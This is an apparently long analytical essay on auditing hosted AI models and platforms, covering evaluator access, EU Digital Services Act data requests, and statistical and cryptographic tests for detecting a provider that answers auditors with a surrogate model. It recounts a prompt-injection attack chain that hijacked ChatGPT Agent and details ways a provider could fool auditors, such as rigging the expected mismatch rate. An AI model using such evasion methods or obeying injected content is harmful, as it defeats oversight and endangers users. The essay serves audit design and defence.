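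CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent in 2025 shows how early access can help evaluators find flaws. OpenAI gave the team early access, which it used to learn how the system was built, and the team later attacked the released product. It found two new vulnerabilities but at first thought they were useless to an attacker, because other protections blocked their use. The team then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent through the material it reads, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the reports, according to TMCnet.

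A skilled outsider might have found the same flaws in the released product, so the case doesn't prove that privileged access was necessary. It does support the claim about speed, because the team already knew the architecture when it began and had people at the company ready to act on its report. The AISI tests with protections lifted and the search through OpenAI's monitoring code required cooperation. Only a test before release can stop a dangerous model from reaching any customers.

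It is harder to say how many failures come from mistakes and how many from deceit. OpenAI chose which successes to describe in its 2025 post, and a company hiding something would be unlikely to publicise an audit that missed it. Still, the case for deep access holds even if deceit isn't rare. Honest mistakes can hurt as many people as deceit can, and evaluators who gave up privileged access to avoid being fooled would lose their best means of finding those mistakes.

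### The tested version and the customer's version

Even a thorough, honest test describes only the version that the evaluator received. The provider may keep training the model afterwards, so a result from an early version may no longer hold at launch. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, OpenAI said it had given assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. Fixing the problems that evaluators report also makes their results out of date. After OpenAI retrained a model in response to AISI's reports, AISI's earlier results no longer described it exactly.

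A version without safeguards differs by design from the one customers use. If it explains how to make a weapon in 40 out of 100 attempts, the customers' version could do so anywhere from zero to more than 40 times, depending on its filters and instructions.

The difficulty is greater with a provider that cheats. METR accessed GPT-5.6 Sol through an interface that OpenAI ran, and such an interface does not prove which weights produced its answers. On-site evaluators can inspect more, but none of the four tasks announced in November is to compare the models they study with those that paying customers receive. A provider could route customers to a cheaper model, so a correct finding about the weights under study may not apply to the model customers use. To show that it does, the evaluator needs further evidence, such as a technical match between the two models or answers collected through an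 account that the provider does not associate with the audit.

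## Research APIs and data access under the Digital Services Act

OpenAI and Anthropic admit embedded evaluators voluntarily, so they can limit what the evaluators see. In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) obliges the largest online services to share data with some researchers who study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. The duty applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission has designated them.

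Researchers often collect platform data through a research API, an interface that lets their software retrieve records automatically. This access is disclosed, because the platform runs the API and knows which researchers it has let in.

### Public data and internal data

Article 40(12) of the Act covers data that anyone can see on a service, such as public posts, likes and shares. Article 40(4) covers data that only the company holds, such as which posts a particular user saw or the results of the company's tests of its algorithm. According to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*, Victor Alamercery, a Commission representative, said in Paris in November 2026 that researchers had never had access to such internal data before.

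Researchers apply to the platform itself for access to public data. Staff at non-profit organisations can apply as well as academics (European Commission, 2025). The platform decides who qualifies, even if it does not want the research done. In the first year, applicants met inconsistent forms, stalled requests and poor data, according to the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre. In March 2026, Snurblog, the blog of the media researcher Axel Bruns, reported that X rejected about three quarters of applications while TikTok approved about three quarters.

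The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for making access to public data unduly difficult. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to fix this. X promised free access, faster vetting, and terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers from scraping (automatically collecting) public data. It has six months to make the changes and must then submit an external audit, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, doubts that the promises will last, citing a tracker of researchers' correspondence with platforms in which X had granted no applicant direct access.

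### Applying for internal data

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure for accessing internal data. It was adopted on 1 July 2025 and took effect on 29 October 2025. National regulators called Digital Services Coordinators handle the applications, and the platform does not choose the researchers.

1. The lead researcher applies through an EU portal, either to the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base or to the one in the researcher's own country.
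2. A researcher's own coordinator can only give an initial assessment. The platform's home coordinator decides, and for most of the largest services that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.
3. The coordinator checks that each applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of relevant commercial interests and will publish the results free of charge. The application must also disclose the project's funding, explain why the study needs the data and describe how the team will protect them.
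4. Within 80 working days, or longer in justified cases, the coordinator either explains its refusal to the researcher or sends the platform a "reasoned request". This sets the dates on which access starts and ends, and the form it takes.
5. The platform can ask for changes if it cannot get at the data itself or if sharing them would create significant vulnerabilities. Commercial considerations do not automatically justify a refusal. If the platform disagrees with the coordinator's answer, it can propose mediation at its own expense.
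6. The platform gives access and supplies the documents researchers need to understand the data, such as codebooks and logs of changes. The coordinator can later end the access if a researcher no longer meets the conditions.

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes one of the first applications for data access, which failed on five of seven conditions. Goanta and Iamnitchi's three-person team, from two Dutch universities, was trying to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They wanted public posts that they could not retrieve reliably through TikTok's API, and internal data on reshares, reported content and TikTok's enforcement of its rules. They applied to the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and the Irish coordinator refused the application on 19 February 2026.

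The team's members worked full time at universities, but the team could not prove its vetted status because the supporting documents were not in an official language of the Irish coordinator. The coordinator also wanted more information about the team's independence, data security, reasons for requesting the data and publication plans. Goanta and Iamnitchi blame much of this on themselves. They write that they had prepared a research proposal when they needed a legal filing backed by their university's lawyers and security officers.

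### What the platform learns before it supplies the data

The platform learns the research topic from the reasoned request, before it starts to prepare the data. The request also describes the data the researchers want, including their format and scope. The coordinator publishes the topic, the description of the data and the form of access on the portal, and can add the researchers' names and contact details to the request if the platform needs them to provide access.

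The coordinator's reasoned request to the platform does not have to include the planned analysis described in the researchers' application. The platform may therefore not know the exact hypothesis, but it can often guess it from the data requested. If a team studying election interference asks for reported posts from the month before a vote, along with the platform's decisions on them, the platform can tell that the team will check whether the platform left up posts it should have removed.

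A platform that disputes the coordinator's decision can gain up to 65 working days, or 13 weeks. It has five working days after the decision to request mediation, the parties have 20 to start it, and the mediation can last 40, although the coordinator can decline to take part. The platform could use the time to settle a real security concern or, if it is dishonest, to work out which records would embarrass it.

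The platform may also be able to watch the analysis. For sensitive data, the coordinator can require researchers to work in a secure processing environment, which is a controlled computer system. The regulation allows the platform to operate this system. The operator must give each researcher a unique identity and keep logs of access. These rules protect users' personal data, but a platform that operates the system could also learn from the logs which records the researchers are interested in.

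The law probably cannot avoid disclosing the request to the platform. Only the platform can find the internal records, and it has to know which ones the researchers want in order to retrieve them. It also needs some details of the request to object on security grounds.

Past records have one advantage over a live test, which is that the provider produced them before it knew about the study. If researchers ask for answers that a chatbot gave customers last spring, the provider can't go back and serve a surrogate model. To mislead the researchers, it would have to alter or omit records, and a customer who had kept a copy of a conversation could expose the change. A company that breaks the DSA also risks a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue.

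### Applications and enforcement in 2026

Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, and some covered AI features. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a mid-September talk in which Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS said that coordinators had not yet approved any application for internal data. Platforms must publish catalogues of the internal data that researchers can request, but Weller called these superficial. Researchers therefore have to guess what a company records before they can ask for it.

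The national coordinators vet researchers, while the Commission is responsible for making platforms comply. The Commission's decision against X concerned public data. No application had been approved by mid-September, so nobody had been able to test whether platforms supply complete and accurate internal data under the new procedure. The Commission opened an evaluation of the whole Act in December 2026 and aims to finish it by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*.

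### Which AI services the Act reaches

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot designated under the Act, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. The Commission called it a "hybrid service" because it answers users' prompts and can search the web to do so. OpenAI counted about 159.1 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function over the six months to 31 March 2026, more than three times the threshold for designation.

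OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional obligations, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. If a researcher applied for internal data at the start of January and the coordinator took the full 80 working days, the decision would come around the end of April.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the researchers could study. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the obligations apply to its search function, which only some of its users use. A team studying dangerous medical advice would have a good case for requesting records of answers based on a web search. Its case would be weaker for answers the model gave without searching, even though a user might not notice the difference. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the Commission's supervision to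 settle many such questions over the coming months.

Google and Bing were already designated as search engines, and search companies are adding AI to their services. But as Weller pointed out, the Act has no separate category for very large AI services. A chatbot that cannot search the web would be hard to classify as a search engine, and any chatbot with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU falls below the threshold for designation.

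Even for a service it covers, Article 40 is a poor substitute for the access that embedded evaluators get. The delegated regulation's examples of data that researchers can request are mostly records, such as users' viewing histories, the results of product tests and logs of changes to moderation systems. They do not include model weights or a version of the model without safeguards. The list is open-ended, so a researcher could ask for either, but the platform would probably object that sharing it would create a significant vulnerability.

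### When supplied data misled researchers

Researchers had trouble with platform data long before the delegated regulation. Social Science One was a partnership meant to give academics access to Facebook data. According to a brief account by Godinot and colleagues, Facebook repeatedly delayed the data, and what researchers eventually received contained errors that undermined published academic work. Peer review is unlikely to catch such errors, because reviewers can check whether an analysis follows from a dataset but usually can't check the dataset against a company's own records.

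Godinot and colleagues report that the algorithm changed without notice during the 2020 Facebook election study. Such a change can make data misleading even if every record is accurate. Suppose researchers measure a feed for two months and find that 2 per cent of its posts are misleading. If the company changed the algorithm halfway through and the rate fell from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, the average describes neither version. Researchers who don't know about the change may present the average as what users normally see.

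The delegated regulation requires platforms to give researchers the change logs they need to understand the data. The platforms write those logs themselves, so an independent record of what users saw would still be useful.

In the third case, researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official API and its public interface during the 2024 European Parliament elections, according to *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* by Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues. The paper's introduction does not quantify the discrepancies, but it explains that they were found by comparing the API with another source, and that nothing in the API's output had looked suspicious by itself.

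Garcia Bourrée and colleagues present the TikTok discrepancies as a sign that companies manipulate what auditors see. The discrepancies alone can't support that conclusion, because a broken API can also return data that differ from what users see. Goanta and Iamnitchi call TikTok's research API "mysteriously incomplete and buggy". Godinot and colleagues list mismatches between the data and users' experience as a practical obstacle to auditing, and discuss deliberate manipulation separately. Facebook's errors and its unannounced algorithm change don't establish an intention to deceive either, because companies make mistakes and change their algorithms for reasons unrelated to research.

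The pattern of a discrepancy may indicate its cause. Suppose a platform's public pages show 1,000 videos on a topic and its API returns 900. If the missing 100 resemble the rest, a technical fault is a reasonable first guess. If nearly all of them break the platform's rules, the auditor has more reason to suspect concealment. But there could be an innocent explanation, such as the API automatically withholding videos that moderators are still reviewing. The auditor would need internal records or testimony to tell this apart from concealment. Outside measurements also left the cause uncertain in the Volkswagen and Uber cases, until the companies themselves admitted what they had done.

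An auditor can reject bad data without proving intent. A study based on the 900 videos would be wrong whether an engineer or an executive caused the others to be missing. Intent matters for the penalty, and for whether the auditor can trust the platform to correct the problem.

The Commission accepts that researchers need to check the data platforms give them. Alamercery acknowledged a need for "triangulation", and Alliancy lists advertising registers, transparency reports and court documents as possible sources for cross-checking. The first two are less independent than court documents because platforms produce them. Meta's deletions from its Ad Library in Japan showed that a company can alter a public register to influence what people find when they search it. Weller recommended supplementing DSA data with scraping and data donations, in which users give researchers copies of their own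 records. A platform can still influence what it shows those users, but it has less opportunity to tailor the data to a study it knows about.

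## Why one disclosed source cannot expose a cheating provider

A theoretical argument supports Weller's advice to supplement official data with scraping and donated records. If an auditor's only information about a service comes through an interface the provider controls, no analysis of the answers can reveal consistent cheating. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits*. Fairwashing means giving auditors answers that make an unfair system look fair. They have since rewritten the paper as *Leveraging Imperfect Sources*, with a statistical test that uses a second source.

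### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The provider knows which queries come from the auditor.
2. It can answer them from a surrogate model and leave its customers' model alone.
3. At least one possible surrogate passes the audit.
4. The auditor sees only the answers.

Suppose an honest company runs a model that meets the standard, while a cheating company gives its customers a model that fails but answers the auditor from an exact copy of the honest company's model. The auditor receives the same answers from both, so any rule that passes the honest company also passes the cheating one. Asking more questions does not help, because the copy answers those the same way too. A stricter pass mark does not help either, as long as some model can meet it.

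A pass therefore shows only that the audit endpoint complied during the test, and the auditor must trust that the provider's actual service also complies. A fail is more informative, because a provider with a surrogate ready would have used it.

The premise that the provider knows the audit queries clearly holds when it runs a separate audit endpoint. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) assumes the worst case, in which the provider also receives all the queries at once. Auditors usually send them one at a time, so a provider that wants to alter as few answers as possible must decide on each before seeing the rest. A provider with a full surrogate doesn't need to plan which answers to alter.

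The same paper looks for an audit in which the premise that some surrogate passes does not hold. An auditor may already know roughly what good answers look like, for instance from its own set of correctly labelled loan applications, and can reject answers that differ too much from them. A provider that knows what the auditor expects can always choose answers that look both fair and honest, so the auditor has to keep its examples private. The provider can then hide only a limited amount of unfairness before its answers become implausible. This check catches a provider that has to make its answers less accurate to pass, but it would not catch one that gives auditors a better model than its customers get, because the better model's answers would fit the auditor's examples more closely.

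### Objections to the argument

White-box access lets the auditor see more than the model's answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much this helps. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer that sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to flip the decision while keeping the model's confidence about the same. A detector given only the yes-or-no decisions had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of how many queries or how much compute it had. On average, the AUC rose by 0.08 when the detector was also given the model's raw score, by another 0.06 with the internal layer nearest the output, and by 0.05 with the layer nearest the input.

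But the simulated developer lied about the input, and the detector looked for a mismatch between the query and the internal signals. A surrogate processes the auditor's actual query, so its internal signals match its answers. White-box access therefore weakens the conclusion only if the auditor can show that the inspected model is the one serving customers.

Heavy penalties do not change any of the four premises. They make cheating less attractive, but a regulator can punish it only after someone detects it, and a single-source audit cannot detect it.

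Whistleblowers can expose a cheating provider, and internal documents revealed how Meta had cleaned up its Ad Library. But a leak is a second source, so it doesn't show that an audit with only one source can catch cheating. The auditor also cannot arrange for a leak before it issues a certificate.

The cost of maintaining a surrogate is also a deterrent, though probably a weak one. The provider has to run a second model and update it along with the first, but auditors send only a tiny share of the provider's traffic. The provider may not even need a second model, since changing two answers out of 400 was enough in the fairness example from Godinot and colleagues.

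An auditor might hope to leave less room for cheating by testing more cases. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room remains when a company answers the audit honestly and then deploys a different model, which agrees with the audited one only on the cases the auditor checked. Let *N* be the number of people whose decisions the company could change to widen the gap between two groups, *B* the number of cases the auditor can check, and *s*<sub>max</sub> the size of the larger group. However well the auditor chooses its cases, the company can widen the gap by at least

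(*N* − *B*) / *s*<sub>max</sub>.

If an audited model approves half the people in each of two groups of 500, the provider could approve the 250 refused people in one group and refuse the 250 approved people in the other, so *N* is 500. If the auditor checks 100 cases, the gap in approval rates can still grow from zero to 80 percentage points. Checking 400 cases reduces that to 20 points. The calculation assumes that the provider can build a model with any pattern of decisions, and in experiments with two common types of model the gap grew less than this. More testing limits the damage but does not remove it, and it offers no protection if the provider also changes the answers during the audit.

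### Adding a second source

A two-source audit compares answers from the audit endpoint with answers obtained by a route the provider does not control. The auditor might put 750 questions to the endpoint, repeat some of them from ordinary customer accounts, and count how often the two answers disagree. A surrogate that behaves differently from the customers' model produces disagreements. This method assumes that the provider does not recognise the covert queries and use the surrogate to answer them too.

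Researchers already audit social media platforms by comparing sources in this way. *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access* (2026) compares data from the two companies' research APIs with the feeds of two sock puppets during two election periods. Sock puppets are accounts that an auditor runs while posing as an ordinary user.

Innocent disagreements between sources can be common. For *TikTok's Research API* (2025), the non-profit AI Forensics looked up videos in TikTok's API and then scraped the site to see which were public. Of 70,239 posts, about 36 per cent had been deleted, were private or were visible only to friends.

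The auditor therefore has to know the rate, *q*, at which the sources disagree when the provider is honest. In the main example from Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, the audit endpoint gives each person's gender, but the public interface shows only a first name. The auditor guesses the gender from the name's last letter, which is correct for 94.2 per cent of the French names in the test. The other 5.8 per cent produce mismatches even if the provider is honest, so *q* is 0.058.

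Now suppose the provider changes a share *g* of the answers it gives the auditor. A comparison shows a mismatch if the provider changed the answer and there was no innocent error, or if it left the answer alone and there was one. If both happen, they cancel out, because a yes-or-no answer that flips twice returns to where it started. The mismatch rate is therefore

*g*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *g*)*q*.

With *q* = 0.058 and *g* = 0.10, this is 0.0942 + 0.0522 = 0.1464. In 127 cross-checks, the auditor should expect about 7 mismatches from an honest provider and about 19 from the cheating one.

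Both counts vary by chance, so the auditor needs a threshold. Suppose it is willing to accuse an honest provider wrongly at most 5 per cent of the time. If the cross-checks are independent, the number of mismatches *X* from an honest provider follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of *c* or more in *n* checks is

P(*X* ≥ *c*) = Σ<sub>*i* = *c*…*n*</sub> C(*n*, *i*) *q*<sup>*i*</sup>(1 − *q*)<sup>*n* − *i*</sup>,

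where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* checks out of *n*. An honest provider reaches 12 mismatches in 6.6 per cent of audits, which is too often, and 13 in 3.3 per cent. The auditor should therefore flag a provider with 13 or more. (The paper's printed procedure flags a count equal to its threshold of 12, which would break the 5 per cent limit.)

The power of the test is the chance that it flags a provider that is cheating. Putting 0.1464 in place of *q* in the same formula gives a power of about 94 per cent. The power falls quickly as the provider changes fewer answers:

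| Share of answers changed, *g* | Expected mismatches in 127 checks | Chance of 13 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 7.4 | 3% |
| 0.005 | 7.9 | 5% |
| 0.06 | 14.1 | 66% |
| 0.10 | 18.6 | 94% |

The second row shows the provider that changes two answers in 400. The test hardly distinguishes this provider from an honest one, because the innocent mismatches obscure the changed answers.

Canaries avoid some of this noise. A canary is a test item whose true production answer the auditor already knows from another source, so a single changed answer reveals manipulation. Godinot and colleagues calculate the chance of catching a provider that changes *m* of *n* answers when the auditor plants *k* canaries. If *s* is the chance that a canary goes unrecognised, the auditor detects the manipulation with probability

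1 − (1 − *s* *m*/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

With *s* = 0.8 and two changed answers in 400, the chance of catching the provider is 2 per cent with five canaries and 18 per cent with 50. If the provider has to change 20 answers, 50 canaries give an 87 per cent chance of catching it. Even a good second source may therefore miss a provider just over the limit, but it probably won't miss one that has to change many answers.

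### Why the provider must not supply *q*

The threshold of 13 depends on *q*, so a provider that can influence the estimate of *q* can disable the test. It knows how many answers it intends to change, so it can work out how many mismatches the changes will cause. It can then persuade the auditor that this many mismatches is normal, for example by supplying calibration data with extra errors.

In the example above, the cheating provider needs the auditor to believe that *q* is 0.146 rather than 0.058. The auditor then expects about 19 mismatches from an honest provider and raises its threshold to 26. The cheating provider still produces about 19, so the chance of flagging it drops from 94 per cent to about 5 per cent. More cross-checks would not help, because the false value of *q* matches the cheating provider's mismatch rate at any sample size.

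The auditor should therefore estimate *q* from independent data, such as census records for guesses based on first names. An estimate from the provider would be useless even if the auditor collected every covert answer itself.

### The experiment on census data

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tried the method on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of US census records. They trained a simple model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and gave each record a random French first name. The model's ratio of positive predictions for women to those for men was 0.24, far below the pass mark of 0.8.

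The simulated provider left this model in place for users and changed some of the women's negative predictions to positive on the audit endpoint. Once it had changed 32 per cent of them, an auditor using the endpoint alone concluded that the model was fair. An auditor who cross-checked 127 of its 750 queries had a 70 per cent chance of detecting the manipulation. Cross-checking about 340 raised that chance to 100 per cent but made the auditor's measure of the unfairness much less precise.

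The 32 per cent is a share of women's negative predictions, so an auditor should not use it for *g* in the mismatch formula, where *g* is a share of all cross-checked answers. A *g* of 0.32 would give a power of almost 100 per cent. The reported 70 per cent corresponds to a *g* of a little over 0.06.

The result also depended on how the provider cheated. The table shows the smallest change that got each method past the pass mark.

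| Method of cheating | Manipulation needed to pass | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Change a share of women's negative predictions | 32% | 70% |
| Raise women's scores before the cut-off | 54% | 57% |
| Change only the women closest to a positive prediction | 30% | 37% |
| Change women's negative predictions at random | 36% | 80% |

A careful provider would choose the third method, which roughly halves the auditor's chances compared with the first. The paper defines the first and last methods almost identically, yet their results differ by ten points, which suggests that the exact percentages deserve little weight. In a second experiment, on the COMPAS dataset of criminal defendants, the model was so biased that the provider had to change a large share of its answers, and the test caught the provider almost every time.

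The rewritten paper also gives a formula for the auditor's blind spot, meaning the smallest share γ<sub>0</sub> of women's negative predictions that a provider must change to pass a single-source audit:

γ<sub>0</sub> = ε / (τ − 1/*Y*).

Here ε is the margin of error in the auditor's estimate, τ is the pass mark of 0.8, and *Y* is the share of men with a positive prediction. The formula cannot be used as printed. Because *Y* is at most 1, 1/*Y* is at least 1, so the denominator is negative and so is the result. The problem arises in the proof, which replaces the model's true ratio μ with the pass mark. If μ stays in, the same algebra gives

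γ ≥ (τ − ε − μ) / (1/*Y* − μ).

Suppose half of the men get a positive prediction and the margin of error is zero. With μ at 0.24, 12 per cent of women get a positive prediction, and the provider has to raise this to 40 per cent. It must change 28 of every 88 negative predictions for women, or about 32 per cent. The corrected formula gives the same result, 0.56/1.76 ≈ 0.32.

The paper's formula for the number of cross-checks uses γ<sub>0</sub>, so it has the same fault. Neither the argument about the two companies nor the binomial test uses γ<sub>0</sub>. An auditor can choose the smallest *g* it wants to detect and calculate the power directly.

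### Applying the test to language models

The Adult experiment shows that the statistics work for a simulated provider and a model that answers yes or no, but it is weak evidence about chatbots. A chatbot can word the same answer differently each time, so the auditor first needs a way to decide what counts as a mismatch. The auditor also has no census from which to estimate *q*, and recent measurements suggest that *q* can be large and unstable.

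Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both the API that developers use and the chat interface. They used fresh sessions, turned off memory and submitted the paired prompts within seconds of each other. The APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average, and their repeated answers to the same question agreed more often. Giving the API the chat product's reported system prompt, or changing its settings, did not reliably close the gap. Providers generally do not disclose exactly which model version answers in the chat interface, so the two routes may not always have led to the same model.

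Neither route was reserved for auditors, so an honest provider could produce such a gap. The direction of the gap would also make an auditor suspicious. If the audit endpoint works like an ordinary API and the covert accounts use the chat interface, the provider will seem to give auditors a slightly better model even if it treats everyone alike.

The auditor cannot just subtract 3.4 points either, because the difference varies between systems and tests. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), which measures how far models validate pseudo-science, found that GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web.

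An estimate of *q* may not hold after a model update. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' health questions to two versions of GPT through the API and through ChatGPT, three times each. With GPT-5.3, 98 per cent of ChatGPT's answers and 71 per cent of the API's invited the user to continue the conversation. With GPT-5.4, the order reversed, to 67 per cent for ChatGPT and 99 per cent for the API. The medical content differed much less. An auditor could therefore lower *q* by comparing the substance of the advice rather than its style, but would have to measure *q* again for each version.

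Without the provider's help, the auditor cannot easily measure how much the interface changes answers, because both routes run through the provider's servers. Comparing covert accounts with one another shows only how much answers vary by chance. Pu and colleagues want regulators to make developers offer an API that reproduces what consumers get. If the audit endpoint met that standard, the interface would add little and *q* would be close to the variation between covert accounts. The auditor could then treat a larger difference as a reason to investigate.

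### Answers with no public counterpart

In the 2023 version of the two-source paper, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that if public data are good enough to verify every answer from an audit endpoint, an auditor who collects enough of them can do the whole audit without the endpoint. Better statistics cannot remove this limit. They simulated a video platform that paid a third of its creators ten times as much per view as the others. The auditor could reconstruct every creator's earnings from the public pages, and its measure of unequal pay was 0.776, the same value the unmanipulated API gave.

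Therefore, if an audit needs the endpoint, the auditor cannot fully verify the endpoint's answers from public data. In practice, though, an endpoint that adds no new information can still save the auditor months of scraping, and an imperfect second source can still reveal large-scale cheating.

This limit applies to privileged access. An auditor can check a chatbot's ordinary answers against those given to a covert account. But if the provider supplies a version without safeguards, the auditor cannot learn from any customer account what that version should have answered. Even if the ordinary versions match, the unfiltered one may not be built on the same model.

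## Hiding the questions versus hiding who asks

A covert account hides who is asking, but the provider still reads the question and may recognise it. An auditor can instead identify itself and hide which of its questions count, which protects against a different kind of cheating.

### Two secrets, four cases

The auditor is hidden if the provider cannot use the account, payment, network address or interface to connect a request to the audit. Hiding the questions means that the provider cannot tell, when it finalizes an answer, whether the audit will count that answer. The provider may still be able to read every word of the question.

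| Case | Example | Cheating it stops | Cheating it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both known | Test questions sent to an audit endpoint | None | A surrogate; correcting only the answers that count |
| Only the questions hidden | The provider answers a long list, and the auditor secretly reads part of it | Correcting only the answers that count | A surrogate that answers the whole list |
| Only the auditor hidden | Known test questions sent from an anonymous account | A surrogate for accounts on a list of auditors | Recognising the questions, whoever sends them |
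| Both hidden | New questions, worded like a customer's, sent from an ordinary account | Any surrogate or correction aimed at the audit | Improving the service for everyone while an audit is expected |

The West Virginia road tests kept both the test's content and the tester's identity secret, since the researchers chose the roads and Volkswagen's software had no sign that the car was being tested. An auditor of a hosted model has to give up privileged access to keep both secret.

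Artificial Analysis, a company that compares the speed and quality of hosted models, hides who is asking but not the questions. According to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, it tests each service from its known account and from accounts it registers the way an ordinary developer would. The podcast Latent Space calls this a "mystery shopper policy". If a provider reserves a faster or better model for the known account, results from the two kinds of account should differ.

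But the comparison uses identical requests, so a provider could look for copies of the known account's requests. Artificial Analysis forbids providers from identifying its traffic by account, network address, content or timing, and can remove offenders from its rankings. That adds a penalty for getting caught but doesn't make the copies harder to spot. Sending the covert copy first would help, because the provider would have to answer it before seeing the known account's copy. Matching the two would still expose the covert account afterwards, so the auditor would need a new one for the next round.

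Providers already route requests by content for declared reasons. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, classifiers screened each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter describes how Anthropic's own apps sent flagged prompts to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The coding app Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. Anthropic had declared the screening, so it was not a defeat device, but a dishonest provider could use the same screening and routing to look for test questions.

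### Why running a secret test reveals it

The usual way to hide questions is to leave them unpublished. This works until someone uses them to test a hosted model, because the provider must receive the questions to answer them. The provider can then store them, work out good answers and train its next model on them. The EU gives authorities the power to have access logging disabled, but the provider's machines still have to process each prompt.

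The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI systems on reasoning puzzles, names its test sets according to this exposure. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists 120 "semi-private" tasks and 120 private ones in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test. The foundation uses the semi-private tasks to test commercial models through their APIs. It requires every provider to agree not to store the prompts or answers (zero data retention), but acknowledges that some tasks may still leak over time. It uses the private tasks to score a competition, and only a few trusted parties have access to them.

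A new retention rule disrupted this arrangement for Claude Fable 5. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required all prompts and outputs for its most capable models to be kept for 30 days, including those of business customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. By default no employee can read the stored text, and a tamper-proof log records every exception. ARC Prize still declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have retained its unpublished questions.

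Anthropic's reason is serious, but a system that links related requests to find attackers can also link an auditor's requests, since auditors also repeat and vary their prompts. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that in September Anthropic announced an alternative that keeps the data in cloud storage the customer controls. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed scores for Fable 5 and two later versions, but did not state the retention terms.

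Zero retention protects future tests more than the current one, because a dishonest provider could recognise a prompt and reroute it within a second, then delete it as promised. The auditor also cannot confirm the deletion.

ARC Prize therefore tracks the gap between a model's scores on the public and semi-private tasks, because a narrowing gap can mean that the semi-private set has leaked. It also issues a new version of the test roughly once a year. The gap becomes less useful as models improve, because a model that solves nearly everything will show almost no gap whether or not anything has leaked. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5, 95.8 and 100 per cent on the three versions of the test in November 2026.

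### How the oblivious audit works

The oblivious audit that Godinot and colleagues propose doesn't depend on a promise to delete anything. The provider may see and keep every question, because the secret is which answers the auditor reads. The paper describes it for a model that makes yes-or-no decisions:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large candidate set, for example 2,000 loan applications. Either side can propose it, and the other can ask for additions or deletions.
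2. The provider runs its model on all 2,000 and puts the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a digest, a short code computed from the table. The digest does not reveal the answers, but the auditor can later use it to check that the provider has not changed them.
3. The auditor draws 400 applications at random, includes a few canaries, and reads only those answers. The provider does not learn which ones.
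4. The auditor calculates the gap between the two groups' approval rates. It also compares the canary answers with the production answers it already has.

The third step uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching an entry from someone else's database without revealing which entry. Suppose the table holds four answers, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. It writes a list with a 1 in the third place and zeros elsewhere: 0, 0, 1, 0. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives

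1×0 + 0×0 + 1×1 + 1×0 = 1,

which is the third answer. The auditor encrypts its list before sending it, using a scheme that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The provider can therefore calculate the sum, but it cannot tell the encrypted 1 from the encrypted zeros. It returns an encrypted total that only the auditor can read.

Downloading the whole table would also hide the auditor's choice, but the provider would have to reveal five times as many answers about a model it may regard as a trade secret. Godinot and colleagues write that their protocol gives the auditor only the answers it samples, but the retrieval method they describe does not guarantee this. It arranges the table as a grid and returns a whole encrypted column, so a curious auditor could decode the neighbouring answers too. Preventing that would take another layer of cryptography.

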